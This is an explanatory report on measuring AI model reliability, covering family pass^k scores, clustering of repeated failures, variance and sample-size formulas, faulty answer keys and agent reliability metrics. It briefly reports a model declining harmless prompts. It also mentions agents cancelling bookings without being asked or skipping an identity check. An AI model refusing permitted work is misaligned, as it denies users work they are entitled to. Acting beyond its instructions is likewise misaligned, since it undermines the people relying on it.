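Prompts in a family differ more from one another than Faghih and colleagues' rewordings do. In a published example, the seed prompt shows coloured writing and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. The other three prompts ask about the third letter of each word, every vowel, and the second consonant of each word, and each has its own picture and answer. A user would consider all four the same kind of question. A family therefore tests whether a model has a dependable skill, which is a stricter requirement than handling a change in wording.

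### Scores for 18 models

Each of the 18 models attempted every prompt six times without tools, in most cases at its highest reasoning setting, which makes 58,752 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers against a reference. For a family whose four prompts are numbered $j = 1$ to 4, the two family measures are

$$\text{family pass@}k = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{4}\big(1-\text{pass@}k_j\big),\qquad \text{family pass}^k=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\text{pass}^k_j.$$

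For a family of four prompts, each run four times, family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs succeeds, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 do. Suppose a model is run six times on each prompt and fails only once, on the fourth prompt. It has succeeded in 23 of 24 runs, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is $1\times1\times1\times0.33$, or 33%. If it had failed the fourth prompt three times, its family pass^4 would be zero.

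| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
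| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models average 85.8% on family pass^4, the strict measure quoted at the start. Small differences between models on pass@1 became large on family pass^4. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. About four of the 29.4 points come from harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer, which the researchers counted as failures.

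Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for all 18 models. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of ability. That goes too far, because a family counts as solved if the model answers any one of its four different questions correctly once. A model that always failed one question in each family could still score 100%. Pass@4 for single prompts is a better measure of what a model can solve, and by that measure even the best models practically never solve about 2% of the prompts.

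### Why the 16th power is the wrong prediction

If every run succeeded independently with the same probability, family pass^4 would equal pass@1 to the 16th power. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that would be $0.956^{16}$, or 49%, but the measured value is 80.5%. Across the five best models, the predicted values average about 60%, compared with a measured average of 85.8%.

The prediction is too low because failures cluster on particular prompts. If a model has failed a prompt once, it will probably fail it again, and it solves most other prompts every time. A better prediction raises the measured pass^4, which already includes this clustering, to the fourth power, because each family has four prompts. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this gives $0.938^4$, or 77.4%, only 3.1 points below the measured figure. So about 29 of the 32 points missing from the first prediction arise because repeated runs of the same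 prompt tend to have the same result, and only about three because the four prompts in a family do.

Failing one prompt is thus only a weak sign that a model will fail the others in the same family. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. This complicates the plan of the company in the earlier example, which wanted its staff to handle the kinds of request that a model always fails, because failures were often limited to one question of a kind.

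Different models tend to fail on the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. A second model is therefore less useful as a backup than it would be if the two failed independently.

Shared failures can also point to errors in the answer key. Claude Fable 5.2 re-examined the failures and flagged 3% of the wrong answers, or about 0.3% of all runs, as possibly correct. Such cases hardly matter for a model that fails 30% of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra failed only 2.2% of its runs. If they were equally common in every model's runs, they would make up about one in eight of Astra's failures.

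### Persistent and intermittent failures

The roughly even split mentioned earlier, between prompts that a model always fails and prompts that it sometimes fails, is an average over all 18 models, and strong and weak models differ widely. GPT-6.2 Astra has almost the same pass@4 and pass^4, 97.9% and 97.5%, so nearly all of its failures are persistent, and they amount to about a dozen prompts out of 544. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 83.6% and 52.6%, so it solves 31% of the prompts in some runs but not others.

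Two studies of longer tasks found a similar difference. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the root cause of faults, running each agent three times on the same cases. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved in only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. In *CausalDS* (2026), three models attempted 45 data-analysis tasks ten times each. On the tasks marked pass or fail, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close together as $k$ grew. The two weaker models nearly caught up with it on pass@k within five attempts, while their pass^k kept falling.

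Even strong models can be inconsistent across repeated runs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models in two scaffolds five times on each of 17 engineering tasks. The highest pass^3 was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5, so even the most consistent combination of model and scaffold would fail at least one of three attempts at a task about 21% of the time.

### Where the wrong answers come from

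Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths in a picture (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so a large share of visual errors was expected, but prompts with images still had at least about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as those without.

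Many of the errors were small. In 40% of the cases the judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a well-known version of the question and missed the changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle.

### What extra reasoning changes

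Most current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before answering. In Google's tests, more reasoning mostly removed intermittent failures. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 of 97.9% at both low and very high effort, so the number of prompts it failed on all four attempts did not change, though they may not have been the same prompts. Its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, and its family pass^4 rose from 74.3% to 92.4%.

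The gains from more effort depend on the kind of task. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Averaged over the 18 models, performance improved by 28.5 points on following constraints and by 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse on vision at its highest setting (47.9%) than at low effort (62.1%), although part of that drop may be chance because there were only 51 families.

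Gemini 3.6 Flash's family pass^4 rose from 8.0% with no reasoning to 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. An operator who pays for every token could use low effort and still get 78% of the improvement that high effort gives.

Other results are more mixed. Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose more than accuracy did for all six sizes. On MMLU, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the share answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9. Qwen3 8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy but lost 4.4 points of that share, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

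*FormInv* (2026), a study of reworded mathematical problems, found no systematic effect of reasoning on consistency for theorems of medium difficulty. On harder theorems, rewording affected the two reasoning models less than the other seven models tested, but only by a few points, and the two also differed from the others in ways besides their use of reasoning.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into a consistent part and a part that varies from run to run. The varying part made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer, but it shrank when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. These results need not conflict, because models tend to reason for longer on problems they find hard. Longer reasoning is therefore partly a sign of difficulty, whereas the operator sets the budget, and a larger one helps the model.

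Extra reasoning may help most where a model can check its own steps, as in arithmetic, and may help little or even hurt where the answer depends on a recalled fact or on what a picture shows. This would fit most of these findings, but none of the studies tests it directly. Anyone who changes the reasoning setting of a deployed model should therefore measure consistency again on their own tasks.

### Prompts chosen for failure, and people who fail too

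Google's researchers selected prompts because models had failed them, which pushed scores down. However, a prompt could qualify even if models usually got it right. If five models each solve a prompt 90% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs in total is 88%. The researchers later dropped the easiest variant from many families, which lowered scores further.

Kelly and colleagues reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after they finished collecting prompts, and that the 12 best models did about equally well on seeds and variants. This makes it unlikely that the prompts catch only the quirks of the models used to select them, although newer models from the same companies may share the weaknesses of older ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't make the prompts typical of everyday requests. The scores are good evidence about how models compare and how their failures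 cluster, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own customers will get a wrong answer.

People got a fifth of the original seeds wrong, which raises a different objection. They got 90.8% right on the 136 seeds that stayed in the benchmark, though the selection rule guaranteed at least 75%. A reviewer attributed all 50 errors on those seeds to the people and none to unclear prompts. The researchers also repeated their analysis on the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 hardly changed, ranging from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 for all families. Of the 18 models, 13 had a lower family pass^4 on these 86 families than on the other 50.

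This reply deals with the suspicion that confusing prompts caused the failures. It does not show that models are less dependable than people, because nobody attempted a whole family, or the same prompt more than once. The nearest available comparison favours the models. All four people solved 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%, while 16 of the 18 models have a pass^4 above 63% on single prompts. (Four different people may well vary more than one person who tries four times.)

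Different tasks are hard for people and for models. On the original 315 seeds, people were least accurate in mathematics and symbol manipulation, at 76%, and most accurate in vision, at 84%. On the final seeds, the 18 models averaged 98% in the first category and 83% in the second. The two sets of prompts differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but the five models used to select the seeds showed the same order on all 315 as the 18 models did on the final seeds. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the skills at which people were most accurate and models least accurate.

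Even within the final set, how easy people found a prompt did not predict how well models did on it. The models got 89% right on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on seeds that one person had missed. A manager who checks a model's work only on tasks that look difficult would therefore overlook many of its errors.

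## Choosing how many tasks and runs to use

How many tasks and runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim the results must support. A few hundred tasks may be enough to show that a model solves about 70% of them, but showing that it almost never fails can take thousands of runs. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends running each test item several times, reporting the uncertainty, and doing a power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference. It builds on a draft that NIST released for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It gives no minimum number of items or runs, so evaluators must calculate these themselves.

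### The error of an average

Suppose an evaluator draws $T$ tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one $K$ times. The average score depends on luck in two ways. Another draw would have included easier or harder tasks, and the same tasks could give different results if the model attempted them again. If a task has success probability $p$, the average of its $K$ runs varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/K$. The probabilities themselves vary from task to task with variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. The two variances add up, and averaging over $T$ independent tasks divides the sum by $T$:

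$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{T}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{TK}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. About 95% of the time, the measured score is within two standard errors of the average for the whole pool. Miller (2024) derives the same formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Models A and B from the first example both average 70% on 100 tasks. Model A always solves 70 of the tasks and never solves the other 30, so its variance between tasks is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and its variance within tasks is zero. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/100}$, or 4.6 points, regardless of the number of runs. Model B has a 70% chance of solving each task, so all of its variance is within tasks. Its standard error is also 4.6 points with one run per task, but five runs per task reduce it to $\sqrt{0.21/500}$, or 2.0 points.

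Most models are between the two. The table shows how the standard error for an average of 70% on 100 tasks depends on how much of the variance lies between tasks.

| Runs per task | None between tasks (model B) | One third | Two thirds | All between tasks (model A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
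| No limit | 0 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Model A gets exactly 70% every time, but its score still has an error as an estimate of performance on tasks outside the test. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the first term of the formula disappears, and model A's 70% is exact. A company that has tested every one of its refund procedures needs only benchmark accuracy, whereas a company that has tested a sample of last year's requests needs generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

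NIST also tried a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. On data from 22 models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data.

### How much real agents vary between runs

METR's results for GPT-5 are closer to model A's than to model B's. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

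If a model succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance. With 100 tasks in the same mix, the standard error would be 5.0 points with one run per task, 4.2 with the six runs that METR normally uses, and 4.1 with unlimited runs. The two-thirds figure is approximate, because six runs are too few to establish that a model always succeeds on a task. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

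Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's data for 26 models on 228 tasks. They calculated that if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. The share was higher because two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, not because one run influences the next. The first run on a task is therefore strong evidence of how later runs will go, so Nguyen and Fithian used a statistical model that gives less weight to each additional run of the same task.

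The pattern also appears in robotics. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, had a fresh agent repeat a recovery attempt on a task that had gone wrong. The two attempts had the same result in 54 of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for the weaker Sonnet 5.5.

### Spending a fixed budget

If an evaluator can pay for 500 runs and wants only to estimate the average for the wider pool, running 500 tasks once each is always at least as precise as running 100 tasks five times each. The second term of the formula depends only on the total number of runs, while the first shrinks with every new task. The extra tasks would cut model A's standard error from 4.6 to 2.0 points and leave model B's unchanged. Repeated runs are worth paying for when good tasks are expensive to write, or when the evaluator wants to measure consistency, since estimating pass^4 takes at least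 four runs per task.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4. Further runs can't reduce this variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting what code does. Most of the noise came from the runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

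Some of the budget should go to varying the prompt wording and the judge (the model that marks the answers). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates that the usual standard error for the MMLU exam questions is 57% too small because it leaves out the variation from these choices. In a test of safety classification, disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for only 4%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much as a single pass. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would have cost 120 times as much as a single pass, for a further gain of only 3%.

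Evaluators also have to set aside separate tasks for tuning, because the score will be too high if they adjust prompts and settings on the same tasks that they report. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. With a 500-task benchmark, that could leave only 100 tasks for the final result and raise the standard error from 2.0 points to 4.6. According to the guidance, a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

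### Related tasks count for less

The variance formula assumes that every task is an independent draw, but many benchmarks have groups of related tasks. If a model misreads a passage, it may get all ten questions about that passage wrong. Suppose 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, and the model always either passes all five tasks in a group or fails all five. The test then has only 20 independent results, and the standard error at a 70% success rate is 10.2 percentage points.

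Real families are less uniform, and clustered standard errors allow for any degree of similarity. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average over all $n$ tasks, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster $c$, and the total is then squared. The deviations accumulate if the tasks in the cluster tend to go well or badly together, but mostly cancel if the tasks are unrelated, which makes the result close to the ordinary standard error.

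Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary 0.44, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,030 unrelated questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions are about as precise as 700 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

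Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. An analyst who treated model A's five runs on each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results would report a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 4.6.

For measures such as pass^k or a time horizon, which have no convenient formula for the error, an evaluator can use the bootstrap. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, so the evaluator would draw 79 families at random with replacement, which means that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each drawn family keeps all its tasks and runs. The evaluator recalculates the score, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. (With only a handful of families, this range is usually too narrow.)

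Resampling whole families is important. Nguyen and Fithian treat the 79 families as the units in their confidence intervals, and Kelly and colleagues resample families of prompts in Humanity's First Exam. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired intervals, so evaluators don't have to program this themselves.

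### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A comparison of two models is more precise if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose an old model solves 70 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 75. If they attempted different tasks, the standard error of the five-point difference would be 6.3 points, and the 95% interval for the improvement would be −7.4 to 17.4 points. Now suppose they attempted the same tasks, and the new model solved seven that the old one failed and failed two that the old one solved. Because both models had the same result on the other 91 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.0 points and the interval narrows to −0.8 to 10.8. This interval still includes zero, so even the paired result doesn't quite establish that the new model is better.

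Pairing helps because models tend to find the same tasks hard. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and shared difficulty makes the last term large. It also changes the value of repeated runs. Most of the variance in GPT-5's own score lay between tasks, where more runs don't help. In a comparison, much of that variance cancels, and the noise from the runs of both models remains. Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that run noise was usually the larger one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. With pairing and averaging over many runs, 2 to 4 points were enough.

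Wang also offers a rule of thumb for reading leaderboards. When each model ran once on each task, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of a single score. For two models near 70% on 500 shared tasks, a gap of less than four points could easily be due to chance.

To plan a comparison, an evaluator chooses the smallest difference $\delta$ worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

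$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances within questions, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three points requires 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. However, Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$ in this example. Two models with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have an $\omega^2$ of 1/12, which gives 727 questions.

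More importantly, the example assumes no noise between runs. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance within questions is 1/6 for each model. The evaluator then needs about 3,600 questions with one run per model, or about 1,300 with five. Few agent benchmarks are that large, so most can't reliably detect a three-point improvement in generalized accuracy unless the two models are very similar.

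Evaluators can detect smaller differences if they limit the claim to the tasks in the test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. In that analysis, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. These numbers match a calculation that assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and ignores variation from the choice of issues. A gain detected this way applies to those 500 issues, but not necessarily to others.

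### How many clean runs support 99%

A company may want to know that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time before letting it work unattended. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under this approximation, called the rule of three, a claim of 99% reliability requires about 300 runs with no failures, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. A single failure raises the number of runs needed by more than half.

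| Success rate to support (95% confidence) | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test can allow more failures if it includes more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control programs trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. The test needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

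A model has to fail much less often than once in 100 runs to have a good chance of passing the 99% test, which requires 299 runs without a failure. Its chance of passing is 22% if it fails once in 200 runs on average, and 74% if it fails once in 1,000.

The 300 runs must also be independent samples of whatever the claim covers. Ten clean runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but for a model like A they count as only 30 results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. One clean run on each of 300 random tasks supports an average success rate of 99% over the pool. It doesn't support 99% on every task, because a model that fails every run on one in 200 tasks would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 runs. Showing 99% on one particular task, such as a standard refund, takes about 300 runs of that task, preferably in the different wordings customers use.

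*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) presents a system that translates plain descriptions into a modelling language for engineers and corrects its output until a checker finds no errors. The system succeeded in all 604 pairings of a prompt and a model, which supports a success rate of about 99.5% for similar requests with the same mixture of four models. This figure treats the pairings as independent. If the four models shared the same 151 prompts, and prompts were the main source of failures, the supported rate would be closer to 98%.

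### Wrong answer keys

A test can't establish that a model succeeds 99% of the time if 1% of the test's answer keys are wrong. A perfect model would then fail one run in 100 on average, and would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. More runs would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Many well-known benchmarks have far more errors than that. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined parts of 15 older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K and up to 30% of those in the reading tests were faulty. On most benchmarks, more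 than half the apparent model failures came from such faults.

The researchers call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible. On most of them, no leading model of January 2025 got everything right, although the questions were easy. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Developers had been dismissing the last 5% of errors as benchmark noise and had missed some real weaknesses among them.

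Harder benchmarks also have faulty questions and grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of 152 cases from three public physics benchmarks. The experts attributed 148 cases to faulty questions or grading and four to the models. Removing the faulty questions and correcting the grading raised the average scores by 46 points.

Inspecting only the answers that a key marks as wrong creates a bias, because it finds faults that lower a model's score but misses those that raise it, such as a wrong answer in the key that the models also give. For this reason, Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower limits. An evaluator who wants to certify a model should also check a random sample of the answers marked as correct.

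Statistics can narrow the search for bad answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the results of many models to flag suspicious items. On inspection, 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Checking only the flagged items would save a great deal of work, but a 3% fault rate among the rest is too high for a test meant to support a success rate of 99%.

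## Measuring an agent's reliability beyond its success rate

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter to the company using them. One may fail when a customer writes casually, report high confidence in wrong answers, or cancel a booking without being asked. Rabanser and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose twelve metrics for such differences, grouped into four dimensions that recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants.

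| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
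| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better, but an overall reliability of 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent works 87% of the time. Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this for agents yet, because agents meet requests and web pages that no one listed in advance, and because it is often unclear what counts as a failure, for example when an agent reaches the right result by skipping an identity check.

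### Consistent success and consistent failure

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of a task agree. If a share $p$ of an agent's runs on a task succeed, the task's score is

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all runs fail, and 0 if they split evenly. If an airline's agent correctly approves the same refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two, the task scores only 0.04.

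| Success probability on a task | Outcome consistency | Average result with five runs | Chance that all five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The last row is the price of separating reliability from accuracy: an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether agents are becoming steadier or merely solving more tasks, and a score that rewarded success could not distinguish the two. In Rabanser and colleagues' own summary, accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability their nature. The reader, however, can't interpret outcome consistency without the accuracy next to it. With five runs per task, the two numbers together give pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed:

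$$\text{pass}^2=\text{pass@}1-\frac{1-C_{\text{out}}}{3.2}.$$

Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists two agents, each with an outcome consistency of 0.84, whose accuracies are 68.5% and 12.9%. By this formula, their pass^2 is about 63% and 8%, respectively.

Outcome consistency is also not fully separate from accuracy. An agent with average accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, regardless of its pattern of failures. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so a very accurate agent always scores well. It is also 0.55 at 12.9%, which gives a very weak agent an advantage over a mediocre one.

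Three more metrics cover how an agent gets to its result. Two of them compare the actions in each pair of runs, first by how often each type of action occurs and then by their order. For example, an agent might search, read, edit and test in one run, and search, edit, read and test in another. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four steps, so the order scores 0.5. The third metric measures how much cost, time and the number of tool calls vary between runs. If their standard deviation is typically half the average, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61.

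### Accuracy under changed conditions

The robustness metrics compare accuracy before and after a disturbance. For reworded instructions,

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded instructions}}{\text{accuracy with original instructions}},\;1\right).$$

The other two use the same ratio for tool faults and for changes in data formats.

Because prompt robustness is a ratio, an agent can lose more successes than another and still score higher. On GAIA, the agent with 12.9% accuracy scores 0.66, so its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when the prompts were reworded. The agent with 68.5% accuracy scores 0.77, a fall of about 16 points. The ratio also compares only totals. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it still gets a perfect score of 1. Faghih and colleagues compared answers to the same question in different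 wordings, a method that would have detected those changes.

### Three measures of stated confidence

An agent that recognises when it has probably failed can pass those tasks to a person. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its result is correct. Let $c_i$ be the confidence on task $i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.

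Calibration is the agreement between confidence and success rates. The evaluator sorts the $N$ results into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ in each bin with the share of successes $\bar y_b$, weighted by the number of results $n_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|.$$

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

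$$P_{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{\text{pairs with } c_{\text{success}}>c_{\text{failure}}\;+\;\tfrac12\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs of a success and a failure}}.$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score depends on both properties:

$$P_{\text{Brier}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Three agents that each solve 70% of their tasks show how the measures differ.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
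|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100% on every task | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 95% on solved tasks, 30% on failed ones | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't indicate which results to check. The agent in the last row is less well calibrated but far more useful, because a company could check every result below 50% and find all the errors.

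The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score can rise from 0.70 to 0.80 without the agent getting better at predicting its own failures.

### Safety and the overall score

Compliance is the share of tasks without a rule violation. Harm severity is scored only on tasks with a violation, using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations.

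The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a full set of values for one agent. The agent's consistency is 0.80, the average of its outcome consistency (0.795), the mean of its two action scores (0.806) and its resource consistency (0.811). Its predictability is the Brier score alone, 0.70. Its robustness is 0.92, the average of its scores for faults (1.000), formats (0.894) and wording (0.872). The overall score is 0.81, which doesn't include the agent's accuracy of 60.3%.

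Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well. Their separate safety score has the same weakness, since that agent would score 0.99. A company therefore needs the list of severe violations as well as the score.

### How Princeton tested 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or calculations, and each answer must match a reference answer. People typically get more than 90% right. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that the other 24 had faults, such as answer keys that were wrong or that required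 the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy.

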